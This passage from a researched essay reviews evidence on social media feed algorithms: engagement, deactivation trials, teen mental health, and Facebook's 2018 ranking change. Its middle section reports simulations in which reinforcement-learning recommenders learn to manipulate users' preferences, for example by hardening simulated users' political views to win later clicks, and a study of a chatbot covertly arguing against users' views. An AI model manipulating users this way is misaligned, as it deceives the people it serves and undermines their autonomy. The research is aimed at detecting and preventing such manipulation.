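In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this question with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets in the algorithm's feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

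Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but people might follow angry accounts on purpose. The chronological feed already reflects whom each user chose to follow, so that choice cannot explain any extra anger in the algorithm's feed. Users might still prefer the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow, which is why the researchers also asked about each tweet. According to the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones as follows:

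| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets (all tweets) | 0.06 SD higher |
| Users want to see such tweets (political tweets only) | 0.18 SD lower |
| Anger the author expresses | 0.47 SD higher |
| Hostility towards political opponents | 0.24 SD higher |
| Anger the reader feels | 0.27 SD higher |
| Happiness the reader feels | 0.12 SD higher |

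Users preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (first row), which defenders of consumer choice can cite, but the margin was tiny. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse than showing the latest ones. The alignment account predicts roughly this pattern, since it holds that engagement is a passable guide to value in general but a bad one for posts that provoke people.

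Wanting to see more of something is also an imperfect measure of its value. A reader might be glad to have learned about a war and still not want another tweet about it. Users also gave their ratings in a survey, where they had more time to reflect than while scrolling.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by what users said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets that each user had rated best. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed built on stated preferences could please its users and still be one-sided. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of those for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to include.

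Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' broader values. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, security and caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in each post. They then calculated the correlation between how each user ranked the values and how strongly the feed favoured them, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the posts that the algorithm promoted from among these.

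People had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values, but the algorithm then favored content that went against those values. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but Democrats often replied to posts that went against their values, perhaps to argue, and X's formula gave replies a lot of weight. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since they include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it. For example, a nurse who cares deeply about helping others may use X to follow football.

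Two smaller studies let people say in advance what they wanted. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for a fictional person, they chose more reliable posts and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. The researchers deliberately excluded people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. Choosing for somebody else also removes the temptation that makes it hard to choose well for oneself.

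In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants were interviewed about what they wanted to see, then compared a feed built from their answers with a baseline feed. 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. Another group, who stated their preferences in a more structured, manual way, split almost evenly between the resulting feed and the baseline. These results help the alignment account because they suggest that many people, though not all, can describe a feed they like better if somebody asks them well.

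### Switching the algorithm off

In late 2020, during the US election campaign, outside researchers and Meta ran a much larger test on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. They gave some users a chronological feed and left others with the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms.

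As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the change in time spent cannot show whether people escaped unwanted scrolling or lost posts they cared about. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* suggests that they lost something, arguing that users liked the chronological feed's content less. It also calls a chronological feed a poor comparison for Facebook, because a pool containing every post from every group and every comment by every friend makes sense only when ranked.

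Users with the chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. So Facebook's ranking had been showing users less of one kind of bad material and more of another. Critics who want to bring back the chronological feed would have to accept more posts from untrustworthy sources.

X offers a cleaner test because in 2023 its users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the trial could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

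Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the algorithm kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which is small enough to be chance. People who have used the algorithm for years may already follow enough accounts to keep them interested without it.

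Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, and more of them came from entertainment accounts. News organizations supplied 11% of the posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed. More than two-thirds of participants had said they used X for serious news, so the algorithm gave them less of something they said they came for. This supports Williams's complaint about technologies that lead people away from their own goals, but doesn't prove it, because someone who comes for news may be pleased to find entertainment.

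### Changing what the algorithm favours

A chronological feed is only one alternative, and probably not the best. Other researchers have changed only part of the platform's ranking, using browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them. This method does not need the platform's cooperation, but it works only on computers, and most people read social media on their phones.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day trial that altered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, with no changes for the first three days. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. A browser extension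 pushed them far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. People who saw more of them became angrier and sadder by similar amounts. The researchers could no longer detect these differences when they asked about emotions after the trial, so there is no good evidence that the effect lasted.

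Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience on X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Changing the feed had no clear effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and shared, although likes and shares fell slightly when hostile posts became rarer. At least one improvement therefore seems possible with little loss of engagement, which casts some doubt on Harris's claim that the first company to change would "get killed" by its competitors. A bigger trial might still find a real loss.

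A bigger trial followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
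- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- One added news from 95 credible sources.

Together, the alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.03 SD, and had no detectable effect on well-being. Reports of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.04 SD, mainly because of the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that both rankings may have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

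This is some of the best evidence for the consumer-choice position, because experts designed the feeds to be good for society and users enjoyed two of them a little less. It also shows why alignment researchers need to say who the principal is, since the ranking that serves society may not be the one that serves the user.

People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If X's algorithm had already maximized time spent, an outsider's browser extension should not have been able to increase it. So at least part of what users dislike about X may come from poor optimization rather than a conflict between their interests and the company's, a possibility that Harris's account hardly allows for.

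### Do people use these products more than they want to?

The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured unwanted use more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They used an app to record how long each of about 2,000 American adults with Android phones spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could also use the app to set themselves daily time limits, though nobody paid them to do so. Over 12 weeks, people with this option spent 22 minutes a day less on these services, a fall of 16%. People who were already spending their time as they wished would have had little reason to set limits, so some of the earlier use was probably unwanted.

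The economists paid other participants to cut back for three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it stayed 19 minutes lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three after that. Using the apps less made people want them less later, as one would expect of a habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes a day for someone who spends an hour a day on it. Unlike the 16%, the 31% depends on the model's assumptions, and people who join a study of screen time may worry about their own more than most people do. Even so, the estimate strongly supports the humane-technology critique, though it also means that people want more than two-thirds of the time they spend on social media.

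Someone can also be stuck on an app for reasons unrelated to self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate alone, then asked about an arrangement in which the other students on campus would deactivate too. The researchers said they might carry out the students' choices, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

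| | To deactivate alone | For everyone to deactivate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Student would need to receive $59 | Student would pay $28 |
| Instagram | Student would need to receive $47 | Student would pay $10 |

The usual economic reading of the left-hand column is that TikTok is worth $59 a month to the average student, but the right-hand column shows that the same student would be happier if it disappeared. These students are like the 20 classmates who stay on an app because nobody wants to miss the invitations. A company could truthfully tell a Senate committee that its users value the product and come back every day, even if many of those users wished it did not exist.

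The result weakens the argument that unhappy users will leave and supports the case for rules that apply to everyone at once. It is weaker evidence about adults whose friends are spread over many services. Some students may also have been expressing disapproval of how other people use TikTok rather than reporting harm to themselves.

Neither study shows how much ranking contributes. A chronological Instagram could trap students just as well if all their friends were on it, and the time limits in *Digital Addiction* covered web browsers, which people use for many things besides feeds. The Meta trial shows that ranking adds to the time people spend. To find out whether it adds unwanted time, researchers would need to combine the two designs by giving some people a chronological feed and seeing whether they set fewer limits for themselves.

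### Are people happier without the apps?

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large deactivation experiment, which took place before the US midterm elections of 2018. The researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users, identified those willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for about $100, and paid a random selection of them to do so. Deactivating freed about an hour a day. People who deactivated scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of well-being than people who kept using Facebook. They also knew less about the news, and many used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

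In 2025, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published a much larger analysis, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Some deactivated their accounts for all six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one improved emotional state, a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. In the line of 100 people, that moves the person in the middle forward by about two places.

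| Trial | What changed | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switching X's algorithm on | 0.03 SD worse (could be chance) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switching X's algorithm off | 0.01 SD worse (could be chance) |
| Stray and colleagues (2026) | Five other rankings on three platforms | No detectable effect |
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks without the product | 0.09 SD better |
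| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks without the product, against one | 0.06 SD better |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks without the product, against one | 0.04 SD better |

The ranking trials rule out a dramatic effect on well-being, but not one large enough to account for everything the deactivation trials found. From the published figures, the plausible effect of switching on X's algorithm ranges from a slight benefit to a harm of about 0.1 SD, which is as large as any of the deactivation effects. The evidence in the table is therefore not quite enough to conclude that the product makes people slightly unhappy but its ranking plays no part.

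The deactivation results also have problems. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have reported feeling better. They were also willing to stop for money, so they may have been less attached to the product than other users. And both trials ran just before elections, when a political feed is probably most stressful.

However, a person who quits Instagram while their friends stay on it can spend the time on TikTok instead, and still misses whatever those friends plan on Instagram. If everyone quit, people might be better off than these trials suggest, as the college students seemed to think.

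The average may also hide larger effects on some people. In an exploratory breakdown, the improvement from leaving Facebook was mainly among people over 35, and the improvement from leaving Instagram was mainly among women under 25. Comparing many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance, so these findings need replication. The Instagram result fits a popular worry about young women, but the Facebook result doesn't fit the view that social media mainly harms the young.

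These findings support the humane-technology critique on the direction of the effect but count against it on the size. Harris opened his testimony by warning that persuasive technology "will drive us to catastrophe". An improvement of two places in a line of 100 is much smaller than that warning suggests, though it might still be worth having when billions of people use the products.

### The dispute over teenagers

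The participants in all of these trials were adults, but much of the public argument is about children. In his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Harris cited a 170% rise in the rate of high depressive symptoms among girls aged 13 to 18 between 2010 and 2017, which would mean that the rate almost tripled. That figure looks wrong, and Harris did not name the survey behind it in his testimony.

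In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with an episode of major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 20% in 2017, an alarming increase of roughly two-thirds. This measure is somewhat different from the one Harris used, so it can't settle whether his figure of a 170% rise is correct. But 20% is nearly 170% of 12%, and someone may have mistaken "170% of the earlier rate" for "a rise of 170%".

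The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of this increase. He points out that teenagers' mental health began to worsen in several countries at about the same time, in the early 2010s, when smartphones became common. He thinks phones harmed teenagers by taking time from sleep and friends, breaking up their attention and creating addiction. He recommends keeping children off social media until 16.

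Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed the book in *Nature* and said that the evidence did not support it. Hundreds of researchers, including her, had looked for large effects and found effects that were small, inconsistent or absent. Most of the studies were correlational, and when they found a link, it often seemed to be because teenagers who were already struggling used social media more or differently. She worried that blaming phones would distract people from other causes, such as poverty and violence.

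Part of the disagreement is about how to read small correlations. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Haidt and his collaborators replied that this lumps social media together with television and games, and girls together with boys. For girls and social media alone, they find correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the differences. That is ten times as much but still a small share, and a correlation of any size doesn't show whether social media use lowers well-being or low well-being leads to more use.

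Haidt's best reply is that studies of individuals may miss the main effect. If a whole class moves its social life onto phones, a girl without a phone is lonely too, and comparing her with her classmates will make phones look harmless. Bursztyn and colleagues found the same trap among college students. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers would have to compare whole communities.

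*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) makes one such comparison, using the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.09 SD after Facebook arrived at their college, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. The effect is again modest, and the students were young adults rather than 13-year-olds. But the study is evidence of cause and effect for a whole community, which gives Haidt's position some support.

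The study gives less support to the claim that the algorithm is to blame. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, when most colleges already had the site, so a feed ranked for engagement is unlikely to be the main cause of the harm. The study's evidence points to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which they could do just by looking at other people's photographs.

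Ranking could still make such comparisons worse by choosing which lives a teenager sees. Emily Weinstein, a Harvard researcher who interviews young people about technology, described one case to the Harvard Gazette (Mineo, 2026, *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*). A 16-year-old girl said her feed was full of posts about marrying at 18 and having children by 20, which made that life seem like how "it's supposed to be". Other teenagers had completely different feeds. To learn whether this harms teenagers, researchers would have to assign their feed ranking at random, as Gauthier and colleagues did for adults on X.

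## Do feeds change what people want?

The experiments on ranking and deactivation mostly tested how well feeds serve the preferences people already have. A feed might also cause a preference shift, meaning that it changes what a user wants. This would make feeds harder to judge, because someone who has come to want whatever the feed supplies will look satisfied on most measures.

Harris and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both claimed in 2019 that feeds change what people want. In his June testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Harris described two ways to control human behaviour. A company can build AI that predicts more accurately what will manipulate people, or it can simplify people "by making them more predictable and reactive". He said technology was already doing both.

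Russell made his version of the claim in *Human Compatible*, a book about controlling advanced AI. He argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks learns both what people like and how to change them so that they become more predictable, because it can more reliably choose items that a predictable person will click. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO among the consequences.

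Harris said little about how a feed would make people predictable. In Russell's explanation, nobody at the company has to intend this or even notice it. The algorithm tries many things, some of which happen to change users in ways that produce more clicks later, and it learns to do those more often. Whether a particular feed's algorithm can learn this depends on how its engineers trained it.

### When changing the user pays off

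A feed has to predict what its users want, so it does better when they are predictable. Suppose Omar wants cooking videos on half his evenings and politics on the other half, in no particular order. A feed that can show him only one video an evening will be wrong half the time. If he wanted politics every evening, it would always be right.

Turning Omar into that second person could cost clicks at first. Say he now clicks on 50% of the cooking videos in his feed and 30% of the angry political ones, but one political video would stir him up enough to click on 80% of those that follow. The feed has two videos to show him:

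| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking | Politics | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Politics | Cooking | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Politics | Politics | 0.3 + 0.8 = **1.1** |

A system that maximizes only the next click shows cooking both times and expects 1.0 clicks. A system that maximizes the total shows politics both times, giving up 0.2 clicks now to gain 0.3 later. Engineers can build the second kind with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over many steps. They usually include a discount factor, γ, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Changing Omar pays if:

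**0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ**

This holds when γ is above two-thirds. At γ = 0 the system ignores the future and has no reason to change him.

The jump from 30% to 80% is unrealistically large for one video, but small changes can also increase total clicks if they last. If Omar's interest in politics rose only enough for him to click on 52% of political videos, the system would gain 0.02 clicks on each later video and have a net gain after the tenth.

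A one-step system has no incentive to change people, but it can still do so by accident. If Omar had started out clicking on 55% of political videos, the system would have shown him politics first and stirred him up anyway.

Russell's argument therefore applies to feeds that plan ahead, not to every feed that ranks by clicks. X's published formula is close to the one-step kind, since it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimizing long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta.

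### What happens in simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how rewarding a system only for the next click can fail as a solution. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning system can detect. Stirring up Omar would produce extra clicks whichever system runs his feed, but a system that gets no credit for those clicks can't detect the incentive.

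Krueger and colleagues built a game to test whether such incentives stay hidden. Cooperating in the game loses a learner half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate, and simple ones almost never did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better by the time of the comparison, so the outer layer kept copying them. With large groups of learners, cooperation often became common.

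A company's own testing could have the same effect. If engineers try several versions of a one-step feed for a month and keep whichever raises engagement most, they may select one that changes its users, although nobody designed it to. The same risk applies to other systems trained on people's reactions, including chatbots that learn from users' approval.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. The outer layer made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Most runs ended with only one type of user left. So a feed can end up with a more predictable audience by driving some people away, without changing anyone's interests. The researchers tried rotating learners between separate groups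 of users, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the problem precisely. They compare a trained system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system is exploiting what they call user tampering.

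They then trained a system to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their views. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their existing views. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, and showed them what they already liked.

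This is the behaviour Russell described, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the hardening effect into their simulated users, citing research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. A crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. It is reassuring that avoiding tampering would lose so few clicks, but less so that the system kept learning to tamper, over several rounds of retraining, for so little gain.

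Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to catch changes in users' preferences before a company releases a new recommender system. They trained a model on records of past use to predict how preferences would change under the new system. They then scored the items people would choose against three sets of preferences: those people would have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender system. In their simulation, users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a system could gain by steering everyone towards those tastes.

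| System | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many-step | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Many-step, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The many-step system scores highest in the first column, the only one that engagement data would show. Judged by its users' original preferences, what it gave them had slightly negative value. The penalty prevents most of this, but it lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. Compared with the one-step system, the loss is only about 8%.

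All three groups tested their ideas on simulated users who change in ways a system can exploit. The results show what learning systems would do if real people changed in the same ways, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

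### Looking for rabbit holes on YouTube

Some effective altruists who accept Russell's argument in principle doubt that it describes existing feeds. Changing people is hard, they say, so any gain from it would be too small to distinguish from random variation, and tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Random variation is less of a problem for a very large company. If one video raised later clicking by a tenth of a percentage point, a company could detect the difference with several million viewings in each of two groups, and YouTube has far more than that. But a system choosing among millions of videos would also have to identify which of a user's hundreds of earlier recommendations made the difference, which is much harder.

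Harris thought the effect was already visible. He asked the senators to imagine YouTube's videos on a spectrum from calm, science-based programmes to "crazytown", and said that maximizing viewing time tilts everyone towards "crazytown". His examples included diet videos that led teenage girls to anorexia videos, and Moon landing footage that led to flat-Earth claims. He also cited a study by the investigative group Bellingcat in which more than half of the fascist activists studied credited the internet with their conversion. The study included only people who had become fascists, so it can't show how many others watched the same videos without becoming fascists.

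People often call such a path a rabbit hole. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for rabbit holes as mixed and notes that almost every paper seems to define its terms differently. The methods also have different weaknesses. Some researchers use automated accounts to follow recommendations and record where they lead. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that accounts with no viewing history probably underestimate the problem, because YouTube has no data about them, so it uses accounts with a trained history instead. Other researchers follow real viewers, but cannot separate what YouTube suggested from what the viewers would have looked for anyway.

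In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One took the first video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

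On average, the bots that followed the suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos, though they stayed longer on the homepage. This is strong evidence against the crazytown account of YouTube in 2021 and 2022. It is weak evidence about the years before 2019, because YouTube substantially changed its algorithm that year.

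The bots in the experiment had no preferences for recommendations to change. The experiment shows that YouTube's next suggestions were milder than these viewers' own choices, but not where the viewers' tastes came from. Years of earlier recommendations might have helped form them.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) looked for changes in the people themselves. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support illegal or violent action for causes they believed in. They compared the viewing records of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The first group watched videos with 13% more language of grievance and 7% more anger. However, the anger in their videos fell by roughly 30% over the year, whereas a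 rabbit hole should have made it rise. The study has no record of what YouTube recommended, so it cannot separate the feed's effect from that of grievances people already had.

The randomized trial of X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues tested more directly whether feeds change people. By the end, people who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm held more conservative views on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. This may be because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

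So a feed can change some political opinions, and the change may persist after the algorithm is turned off, though the trial found no clear effect on which party people identified with. The change in opinions supports the broad claim Harris and Russell share, but not Russell's explanation of it. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because their posts drew replies and likes that week, without being rewarded for changing readers.

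### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A system designed to change people's minds ought to do so more effectively than one that changes them by accident. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested deliberate persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period. A third group did too, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

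The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Consistent with the second result, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds, largely by supplying more information faster. People apparently change their minds much more when they get a lot of arguments at once than when conversations about something else carry a slant. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over to the real world.

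The covert result counts against the idea that software can easily change people without their noticing, but it is weaker evidence about feeds. The chatbot could try to persuade people only when the subject came up, which may have been rare, while a feed can show videos on a subject every evening. A feed's selection is hidden, but the videos it selects are often openly persuasive, so a feed can covertly expose people to a good deal of open persuasion.

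### Manipulation, learning and changes of taste

Even if researchers showed that a feed had changed what someone wanted, they would still have to say whether anything had gone wrong. A Quanta Magazine article about Russell's work cites a researcher's report that jogging videos led to videos about ultramarathons as an example of YouTube's tendency to go to extremes. A jogger who takes up long-distance running as a result has different preferences than before, and may be delighted with the change.

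The simplest test, comparing people's preferences with the ones they started with, would count every new interest as damage. Carroll and colleagues call it crude, and prefer to compare people with what they would have become without the recommender system. They approximate that with a random feed, which isn't neutral because it favors whatever producers make most of. Someone who discovered jazz through a good recommendation, and wouldn't have otherwise, would count as having drifted. The researchers accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

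Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition is based on the system's strategy rather than the result. It covers a feed that annoys left-wing users in order to harden their views. It would also cover a music service that, like a good teacher, plays an accessible jazz album first to help the listener enjoy a difficult one later. Both systems try to change a person's preferences. Whether that is wrong depends on what the change is and whether the person would agree to it.

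Another approach is to look at how the change happens. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation relies on deception. This distinction works well for a single conversation, but a feed is harder to classify because it makes no argument of its own. It could show a user only honest, well-argued videos from one side of a dispute, and every video would pass Simon's test even though the selection as a whole would mislead the user.

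Russell suggests that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their preferences may change. Someone might be happy for a feed to introduce them to new music, but not to make them angrier about politics. A service could ask users about this in advance, and their answers would be harder to dismiss than a researcher's opinion of what is good for them. But people can't easily say in advance how they would feel about interests they don't yet have, and a feed that changes their preferences could change their meta-preferences too. Someone who would refuse at 20 to become obsessed with politics might be grateful at 30 to have become so.

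A more modest aim is to remove a system's incentive to change people, which doesn't require deciding which Omar is right. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from giving the system an incentive to keep people the same. They usually prefer removing the incentive, since that leaves people free to change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. It would also deal with the calculated behaviour Russell fears, but it would not prevent accidental changes like the one Omar underwent in the one-step feed. A company would therefore still need to check how its feed was changing people over months and years.

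## What happened when companies changed the target

A company concerned about how its feed affects people can change the interface, the ranking objective or the way it earns money. Companies have tried some of each since 2017, and the results help show what causes the problem. If the objective were the whole problem, a better one should fix it, and the company should be willing to keep it. The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 decision to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", because the whistleblower Frances Haugen later gave Congress internal documents about it.

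### Facebook adopts the slogan

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, took the name of Harris's movement as his goal for 2018, promising to make time on Facebook "time well spent". In January he announced that the News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and less public content such as news and video. He cited research suggesting that passive watching was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of News Feed, explained that the ranking would now favour posts that start conversations.

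Time spent on Facebook had already fallen before the new ranking, so we can't tell from this fall whether the ranking worked. Facebook (2018) reported that showing fewer viral videos and making other changes in the last quarter of 2017 had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. This was about 5% of all time on the site, or roughly two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

Advertising revenue that quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier. Facebook showed only 4% more ads, but the average price of an ad rose by 43%. In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg told investors that people will sit through ads to see something they care about but tend to skip a viral video if it comes with one. Nobody outside the company knows what revenue would have been without the cut. Still, a company can clearly give up some viewing time and keep growing, which would be surprising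 if revenue depended only on how much people scroll and how many ads they see.

### Scoring a meaningful interaction

Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much this would increase posting. The weights therefore reflected two different aims, since a response can get someone to post again without meaning much to them.

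| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without any text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, gives the same figures, except that it lists some event replies at 30 points. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

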